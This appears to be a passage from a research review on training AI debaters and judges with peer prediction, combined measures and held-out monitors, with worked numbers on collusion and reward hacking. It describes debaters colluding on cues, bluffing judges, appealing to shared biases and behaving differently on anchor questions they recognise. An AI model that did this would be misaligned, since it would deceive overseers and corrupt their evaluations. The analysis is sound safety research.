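In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used this score as a reward in reinforcement learning to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to adapt its answers to what the user seems to believe. For each true-or-false question, a model with 3 billion parameters wrote 64 responses, which served as the group. After training, the share of answers that changed under pressure from a user fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Training on correct answers reduced the changes about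 as much. On the same test, their method had little effect on three of the four other models they tried.

This reward avoids the most obvious flaw of majority voting, because a unanimous group that also predicts its own unanimity earns nothing. But it gives the model no incentive to leave that state, and two training runs collapsed onto one answer. The reward is also the same whether a group reports its beliefs or their exact opposite. Mytsyk and colleagues rely on the model starting out mostly honest.

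Mytsyk and colleagues also tried other peer prediction rules. One that guarantees an honest equilibrium even in small groups did not reduce sycophancy, while another with weaker guarantees worked about as well as the Bayesian Truth Serum. Proofs about equilibria therefore seem to be a poor guide to the effects of training. They add that their results are not evidence about correctness, because the reward favours the answer the model already believes and would preserve a mistaken belief.

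### Scoring long answers with a small model

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, extended peer prediction to long written answers, which rarely match word for word. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, the scorer, then estimates how probable each participant's answer is, with and without having read another participant's answer. Participant *s* earns

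score(*s*) = sum over participants *t* of [log Pr(*A*ₜ | *A*ₛ) − log Pr(*A*ₜ)]

where *A*ₛ and *A*ₜ are the two answers. With several scorers, the method adds up their results. The second term plays the same role as *B*, since it removes what the scorer could have predicted anyway. If reading one answer raises the scorer's probability for another from 20% to 50%, it earns log 2.5, or 0.92. If it misleads the scorer and lowers the probability to 10%, it earns −0.69.

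The scorer never has to decide which answer is right. The idea is that an honest, informative answer helps predict the others, including their mistakes. Someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where other people will go wrong.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives participants a higher reward, if all participants and scorers have the same prior beliefs about how answers are related. They call this assumption unrealistic. A further theorem allows different priors if the pool of participants and scorers is large and diverse, but honesty is then only approximately the best strategy. Both theorems assume that each participant has one private answer, which it can report or distort, so they do not cover the situation Gao and colleagues describe, in which participants can coordinate on a cue instead.

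To test the method as a training signal, Qiu and colleagues first trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer the answer with the higher peer prediction score in each of 120,000 pairs. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the scorer had only 135 million parameters. Having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly worked less well.

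The experiment tested the score under easier conditions than ongoing training against it would. Only one of the four copies of the model in each group was told to deceive, so each honest answer was compared with two other honest answers and one from the deceiver. The researchers also prepared the pairs in advance, so the model could not search for new ways to raise its score.

### Why a weaker scorer can work better

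Peer prediction's advantage over model judges grew as the participants became more capable relative to the model assessing them. Model judges did worse than guessing at telling honest participants from deceptive ones when the deceptive ones were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the model assessing them.

Qiu and colleagues compare the scorer to a juror. If the juror can work out the answer alone, an honest witness helps only slightly and a dishonest one does little damage. The gap between their scores widens when the juror has to depend on the witnesses. The pattern also held for a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback.

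A separate test measured how well scores predicted whether individual answers were correct. The participants had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters.

| Size of scorer or judge | Correlation for peer prediction | Correlation for a model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
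| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

The correlations are low partly because each answer is either right or wrong while the scores are continuous. But the change of sign matters, because higher scores went with wrong answers when the scorer had 3 or 7 billion parameters. A developer who upgraded the scorer as a precaution could train models to be less accurate. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing the scorer by testing several on questions with known answers.

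### What happens when most participants deceive

Qiu and colleagues also varied how many of four Llama participants they instructed to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter scorer, a single deceptive participant scored worse than the honest ones. When two or three were deceptive, they scored better than the honest ones.

A scorer with only 0.36 billion parameters did better. Honest participants still scored higher when half the group was deceptive, but the results were mixed when three of the four were. In every group, a given participant also scored higher overall by being honest than by being deceptive if the others stayed the same.

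These results are encouraging about a lone deceiver, but they are weaker evidence about collusion. The deceptive participants were following instructions and had not learned through training which shared falsehoods would best predict one another. Debaters that share a reward can learn such coordination by trial and error. Qiu and colleagues state that their theorems do not cover collusion, and they leave guarantees against it to further research.

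### Contested questions

The method's success also depends on the subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. All these questions had answer keys, so a lack of right answers does not explain the humanities result. Qiu and colleagues suspect that participants' prior beliefs differ less in scientific subjects. If so, the road charge is a particularly bad case for the method, because people's prior beliefs about taxes, cars and fairness differ a great deal.

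Different priors can make peer prediction penalize legitimate disagreement. Suppose 70% of a large panel prioritizes clean air and 30% prioritizes the cost of living. For simplicity, assume the two camps disagree on every question and each votes "yes" half the time. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, two judges from the same camp score 0.50 and two from different camps score −0.50. With randomly chosen partners, a judge in the larger camp averages 0.7 × 0.50 − 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.20, and one in the smaller camp averages −0.20, though both may have listened equally carefully. Training judges on this score would gradually remove the minority view.

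Comparing judges only with others from their own camp would protect the minority, but it would reward each judge for voting as the camp usually does. On a panel of similar AI judges, the problem is instead a bias they all share. If they all oppose new charges and half the questions concern a proposed charge, voting on that bias earns them the same 0.50 as voting on any other cue.

Kong and Schoenebeck's approach is also harder to apply here because it needs an agreed ranking of information from superficial to valuable. A transport economist and a night cleaner each know things about the road charge that the other does not, and part of the dispute is whose knowledge counts as deeper. Spot checks raise a similar difficulty because someone has to choose the trusted evaluator.

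### Scoring judges and debaters

Peer prediction may be more useful for finding out whether judges listened than whether they were right. A developer could record each judge's verdict before the debate and then score agreement only among questions with the same prior verdicts. Suppose two judges have the same priors and ignore every debate. Among questions on which their prior verdict was "yes", they always vote "yes", so their verdicts match as often on different questions as on the same question, and their score is 1 − 1 = 0. If the debates instead change both judges' minds on the same fifth of those questions, they still agree on every question, but their verdicts on different questions match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so their score is 1 − 0.68 = 0.32.

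A positive score would show that something in the debates moved the judges in the same direction. It could be a strong objection about shift workers or a phrase that happens to sway both judges. To find out which, the developer would still have to read the transcripts of the debates where the judges changed their minds.

Rewarding both debaters with the same score would give them a common interest again. Subtracting *B* removes the reward for producing the same verdict every time, but the debaters could still score well by getting the judges to respond to an easily recognised cue. For example, the debaters could learn to make whichever side mentions safety first win, and vary which side that is. The judges' verdicts would then change together for no good reason. It is safer to leave the debaters competing for votes and use peer prediction only to assess the judges.

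The formula by Qiu and colleagues could instead score each argument by how well it helps a small model predict other debaters' arguments on the same question. An argument that explains the main trade-off might score well, because it makes many other arguments easier to predict. But familiar talking points also help predict one another. A debater who alone noticed that the night buses stop before the cleaners finish work might get little credit for it, because no other argument would mention the buses.

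## Combining several measures

Each measure has a weakness that debaters could learn to exploit. Combining several can help, because a trick that raises one may lower another. This works when the measures fail on different debates, but judge consensus, verdict consistency and invariance can all fail on the same debate.

### A verdict that passes every test

Judges who firmly favour the road charge and ignore the debate get the highest possible score, 1, on consensus, consistency and invariance. If a developer combines the three measures with any formula that never falls when one of them rises, no debate can outscore this prior-only verdict. Averages, products and minimums are all such formulas, whatever weights the developer chooses. A debate that settles the question with one decisive argument might tie with it, but takes much more work to produce.

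Judges who ignore the debate reach high consensus only if their prior is firm. If each judge votes for the charge with probability *p* regardless of the debate, expected consensus is *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 0.98 when *p* is 0.99 but only 0.52 when *p* is 0.6.

### Three styles of debate

Three invented debates illustrate what a combined score would select. In a *sound contest*, the debaters make specific claims and answer each other, and the judges disagree somewhat about how to weigh two serious cases. In a *bland debate*, the debaters avoid anything a judge might dispute. In an *appeal to shared bias*, they rely on something that sways all the judges, such as confidently stated statistics.

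| Style | Consensus | Consistency | Invariance | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound contest | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Bland | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Appeal to shared bias | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

All three formulas rank the bland debate first. The developer might therefore add a fourth measure, the share of debates that change the verdict the judges would have given beforehand.

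| Style | Changes the verdict | Mean of four measures | Accuracy on anchor questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound contest | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Bland | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Appeal to shared bias | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.55 |

The appeal to bias now has the highest mean score. Giving the fourth measure more than about 35% of the weight would put the sound contest ahead of the bland debate, but no weighting can put it ahead of the appeal to bias, which scores higher on all four measures. Peer prediction would not reliably separate the sound contest from the appeal to bias either, because it also rewards judges for responding together to an irrelevant cue.

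To separate them, the developer needs information that does not come from the judges' votes. The last column shows accuracy on anchor questions, which are questions with known answers that the developer mixes in with the others. If the developer averages this in as a fifth measure, the appeal to bias still wins, by 0.73 to 0.71, because its high scores elsewhere make up for its poor accuracy. If the developer instead sets a floor and rejects any style with an anchor accuracy below 0.8, only the sound contest is left.

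### Whether conduct on anchor questions carries over

The floor helps only if debaters argue about the road charge in the same way as they argue about the anchor questions. A debater that can tell the two apart could argue soundly on the anchors and appeal to bias everywhere else. It doesn't even have to recognise every anchor. If it recognises a fraction *d* of them, its accuracy on anchors is

0.85*d* + 0.55(1 − *d*)

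This reaches 0.8 when *d* is about 0.83, so a debater that spots five out of six anchors would pass even though it appeals to bias in every debate the developer cares about.

Mathematics problems would be poor anchors for the road charge because they look nothing like it. Factual questions about cities that already have a charge would be better, such as whether bus journeys became faster in the first year. The developer would need to know the answers, and the judge must not know them. These anchors would test whether debaters are honest about buses and traffic, but not how they treat a conflict between shift workers and residents, because that conflict has no recorded answer.

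Kenton and colleagues found signs that tricks learned on one set of problems also win votes on others, so a debater that has learned to fool the judge may do so on anchors too. But all their problems were mathematical, and training did not reward their solver for behaving differently on some of them. Training debaters under a floor on anchor accuracy does reward them for behaving differently on anchors.

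### Keeping old failures among the anchors

Anchors can also lose their value as the debaters improve. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) trained a model on GSM8K. Success required both getting the right answer and putting it in a box, but a separate checker looked only for the box.

They audited the checker by asking how often it ranked a full success above a failure, which gives 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Training raised the model's success rate from 30% to 65%, but the checker's audit score fell from 0.92 to 0.51. The checker was still almost perfect at telling boxed answers from unboxed ones. The formula for the audit score explains the drop:

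audit score = (1 − *q*) × *A*_own + *q* × *A*_cross

Here *q* is the share of failures that meet the checker's requirement. *A*_own is how well the checker ranks successes above failures that break its requirement, and *A*_cross is how well it ranks successes above failures that meet it. Training raised *q* from 0.16 to 0.96, because nearly all the remaining failures were neatly boxed wrong answers, which the checker could not detect. Even with a perfect *A*_own, the checker's overall score would have dropped from 0.92 to 0.52.

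The same audit can give a higher score to a worse checker. Using short texts labelled for emotion, Cieślak and Łubiński defined success as showing neither annoyance nor gratitude. A checker designed to detect annoyance scored 0.68 at detecting it but 0.44 in the audit. A mixed checker that also responded to gratitude scored 0.57 at detecting annoyance but 0.68 in the audit.

A developer who sees a low audit score may retrain the checker on the model's latest outputs. In another experiment, on electrocardiogram data, retraining on overall success made the checker worse at catching failures that the current model no longer produced. Keeping examples of those failures in the retraining data prevented this.

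For debate, this means keeping transcripts in which earlier debaters fooled the judge. Suppose one of the developer's measures checks for invented quotations. Once the debaters stop inventing them, the developer can't use new transcripts to test whether the check still works. The developer needs the old ones for that, in case a later model starts inventing quotations again.

### Averages and minimums over several reward models

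Researchers have tested combined scores most thoroughly on reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores *R*₁ to *R*ₖ from *k* models:

- *mean*: the average of *R*₁ to *R*ₖ
- *worst case*: the smallest of them
- *variance penalty*: the mean − *w* × the variance of the scores

Suppose five reward models score two answers. All five give the first answer a 3. Four give the second a 2, but the fifth has a flaw and gives it a 9. The second answer wins on the mean, 3.4 to 3, but loses on the worst case, 2 to 3. It also loses under the variance penalty, which with *w* = 0.5 lowers its score to −0.52 and leaves the first answer's at 3.

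Coste and colleagues trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and used a much larger model as the gold standard. They reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. In best-of-N searches of up to 12,500 answers, the gold score eventually fell when answers were chosen by the mean score, but not when they were chosen by either of the two cautious rules. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules only reduced the decline, and preventing it also required a small penalty for drifting from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered performance considerably.

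The labels in that experiment came from the gold model, so the five reward models differed from it mainly because of their small size, label noise and random seeds. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences instead and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They compared five reward models built on one pretrained model with five built on separately pretrained models. When they used best-of-N selection to summarise Reddit posts, the summaries chosen by the separately pretrained group beat the original model's in 90% of comparisons, compared with 87.3% for the group with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. Combining the scores with a more cautious rule than the mean made little difference.

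The reward models in both kinds of group also shared errors that no formula for combining their scores could remove. An assistant trained to be helpful wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Training for quality doubled the length of summaries. Training for factual consistency produced shorter summaries that left out numbers, much as a bland debater avoids claims that a judge could dispute. Even the lowest of the reward models' scores for these changes was high. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the scores within a group differ usefully in borderline cases, but can all be wrong in the same way for outputs unlike the training data.

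In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that if reward models' errors average out to zero, training on the mean of more and more of them approaches the result of training on the true reward. If the models share a bias, it approaches the result of training on the biased reward. The damage from an error grows exponentially with the error's size divided by the strength of the drift penalty. Suppose every reward model overrates a certain kind of argument by 0.3. With a penalty strength of 0.1, that error multiplies the argument's odds by e³, or about 20. Halving the penalty raises the factor to e⁶, or about 400.

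*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes extending the worst case beyond the judges a developer has. It considers every reward that has a given correlation with the proxy, and optimises performance under the least favourable one. The correlation describes only behaviour that a reference model already shows, so it doesn't limit how the proxy and the true reward might differ for a new trick.

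### Why cautious rules can encourage collusion

These experiments had no opponent. Applying a cautious rule to both sides of a debate would undo the constant-sum reward. If a debater wins a share *r* of the votes, the variance of the votes is *r*(1 − *r*). With a variance penalty, the two rewards are

solver: *r* − *w* × *r*(1 − *r*)

critic: (1 − *r*) − *w* × *r*(1 − *r*)

The two debaters' rewards sum to 1 − 2*w* × *r*(1 − *r*), which is highest when the vote is unanimous. With *w* = 0.5, the debaters share 1 point after a unanimous vote but only 0.75 after an even split. The penalty therefore gives them a shared reward for consensus among the judges, and so an incentive to collude. The worst-case rule strengthens this incentive, because a debater earns 1 only by winning every vote, and both earn nothing whenever the judges disagree.

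A developer can make the solver and critic compete again by applying the rule to the solver and giving the critic 1 minus the solver's reward. Under the worst-case rule, the critic then needs to persuade only one of the eight judges. If each judge independently favours the solver with probability 0.75, the solver wins all eight votes only 10% of the time. Requiring all eight votes may be reasonable for a mathematical proof. For the road charge, where some judges may have good reason to disagree, both policies would fail nearly every time and the solver would learn very little.

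### Giving one judge several criteria

A developer can also give a single judge a list of criteria instead of asking for an overall impression. Liu and colleagues tested this on open-ended requests. The gold judge wrote specific criteria for each request, and a 14-billion-parameter judge used them to score responses without reasoning first. The criteria raised that judge's agreement with the gold judge from 42 to 61 (100 is perfect agreement). When the judge had already learned from the gold judge's scores, the criteria raised agreement from 88 to 90.

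Models trained against the judge with criteria still learned to exploit it. The training judge's scores rose while the gold judge's eventually fell, as they had without criteria. The criteria made the judge more accurate on ordinary responses, but the same model applied all of them, so a response that misled it about one could mislead it about the rest.

### Stopping each measure at a limit

A developer can push each measure only as far as it remains useful. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the model's wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers used an average of other automatic measures of text quality and variety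 in place of human ratings.

As training raised either reward, this quality score first rose and then fell. The researchers call a reward's value at this peak its proxy point. Because the rewards were correlated, the best combination of limits differed from the two separate proxy points. A developer who sets a limit for consensus while ignoring invariance could therefore choose the wrong value.

The best method kept the model as close as possible to its original behaviour while holding both rewards at their proxy points. During training, it increased the weight on a reward when that reward was too low and reduced it when the reward was too high. It outperformed ordinary training with fixed weights, and its results were more stable when training lasted three times as long. Holding the rewards 10% above or below their proxy points gave worse results.

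However, finding the limits required the quality score, and Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that every version of their method needs some access to the true objective. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later reimplements the method with a language model as the reward model, but still finds the limit by comparing that model's scores with a gold model's.

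A developer could use anchor questions to set limits. If accuracy on the anchors peaks when consensus is 0.85, the developer could make that the limit for all debates. But the limit could be too high for the road charge, because a good debate may rightly leave judges split on that question, even though it should bring them to agree on most anchor questions.

### What happens to aims that no measure covers

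Adding measures narrows the gap between proxy and target, but the measures will probably still omit some aims. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse how optimisation affects the omitted aims. In their model, the system's objective includes only some of the features of the world that people care about. These features compete for limited resources, so once the resources are fully used, increasing one feature means reducing another.

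They prove that if optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible level there. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a feature in its objective. That would improve its score, so it would not have finished optimising.

One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. The system optimises only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and the two quantities in each pair change together.

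| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The true total rises at first because revenue and engagement started so low. It then falls below its starting point while the proxy total keeps rising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the loss has no limit roughly when omitted features can fall so far that no possible gain elsewhere can make up for it.

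In a debate, the scarce resource could be words. A critic limited to 100 words can use them to make points that raise its score or to raise the concerns of people whom no judge represents. If no measure rewards raising those concerns, the theorem predicts that they will disappear from the debate. The prediction is weaker when an omitted aim also helps the measured ones, as when a fair account of the other side's case wins votes. The model rules out such help by treating every feature as a competitor for resources. The prediction is also weaker if training stops long before the final state.

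Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that the designer either update the objective at intervals, adding features that have started to decline, or limit how far the system moves any feature from its starting level. A debate developer taking the first approach could read transcripts after each stage of training, notice that the debaters no longer mention shift workers, and add a measure for them. This works only if someone notices the omission in time. The second approach, a penalty on drift, doesn't require anyone to know what is missing, but it also limits improvement.

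### Holding some measures out of training

A developer can also reward some measures and monitor others for warning signs. The reward might be the usual constant-sum vote share, so that an adversarial critic provides some protection during training. The developer would record consensus, consistency, invariance and anchor accuracy without rewarding them.

If consensus climbs from 0.75 to 0.95 while the share of debates that change the verdict falls from 0.30 to 0.02, the debaters have probably become bland. A shift towards appeals to bias would be harder to detect, because all the label-free measures would improve and only anchor accuracy would fall.

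An alarm must also fail in different ways from the reward. Eisenstein and colleagues first evaluated their trained models with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. When they switched to a language model that had not seen those data, they found more reward hacking. Liu and colleagues rewrote their held-out gold judge's instructions to target the trick that had fooled it, but the judge still failed to detect the trick. A judge from another company, or one with a longer list of warnings, may therefore be a weak alarm.

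*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), describes how rewards become more open to shared errors and exploitation as they depend less on independent evidence. When models, tasks and evaluators develop together, they may adapt to one another while performance by independent standards stagnates. The survey recommends evaluating the feedback separately from the model that learns from it. For debate, that would mean testing the judge on old and new transcripts with known answers, as well as tracking who wins.

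Some warning signs can be detected with only the judge used in training. Kenton and colleagues pitted solvers against critics from slightly different stages of the same training run. Against a fixed critic, later solvers won more often until training was about 40% complete, and then the pattern became inconsistent. Accuracy on new problems levelled off at about the same point. A developer without an answer key could have made the same comparison of win rates and concluded that further training was doing little. But a solver that is getting better at bluffing would also beat earlier critics, so a rising win rate doesn't show that the arguments are improving.

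### Choosing the best checkpoint is also optimisation

Held-out measures lose some of their independence once a developer uses them to make choices. For example, a developer might save 20 checkpoints (versions of the model) during a training run and release the one with the highest held-out score. If the scores were independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest would be on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The developer would have optimised for the measure by that amount, even though no debater trained on it.

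If the held-out score is true quality plus an independent error of the same variance, half of that advantage is quality and half is error. The chosen checkpoint is probably better than average, but by less than its score indicates. Twenty debate protocols with 20 checkpoints each give 400 options, and the highest of 400 independent draws is about 3.0 standard deviations above the mean. Neighbouring checkpoints are usually similar, so the real effect would be smaller.

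Choosing among 20 checkpoints with a held-out measure puts much less pressure on the measure than training on it would. The choice conveys at most 4.3 bits of information, about as much as four yes-or-no answers, whereas training uses a reward from every debate. A held-out measure can therefore stay reasonably reliable after a few such choices. The pressure builds up if the developer changes the protocol every time an alarm goes off and retrains until the alarm no longer does.

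Floors are also vulnerable to repeated attempts. A checkpoint whose true anchor accuracy is 75% has about a 15% chance of passing an 80% floor on a test of 100 anchors. If the developer tests 20 such checkpoints on separate sets of anchors, the chance that at least one passes is about 96%.

Testing the chosen checkpoint on new debates removes the error that came from luck, but not a bias that the judges bring to every debate, because the checkpoint will benefit from that bias again. To detect the bias, the developer needs a measure that wasn't used to choose the checkpoint, such as a set of anchor questions that nobody looks at until the end. If the checkpoint fails on those questions and the developer chooses another, the next test will need a new set.
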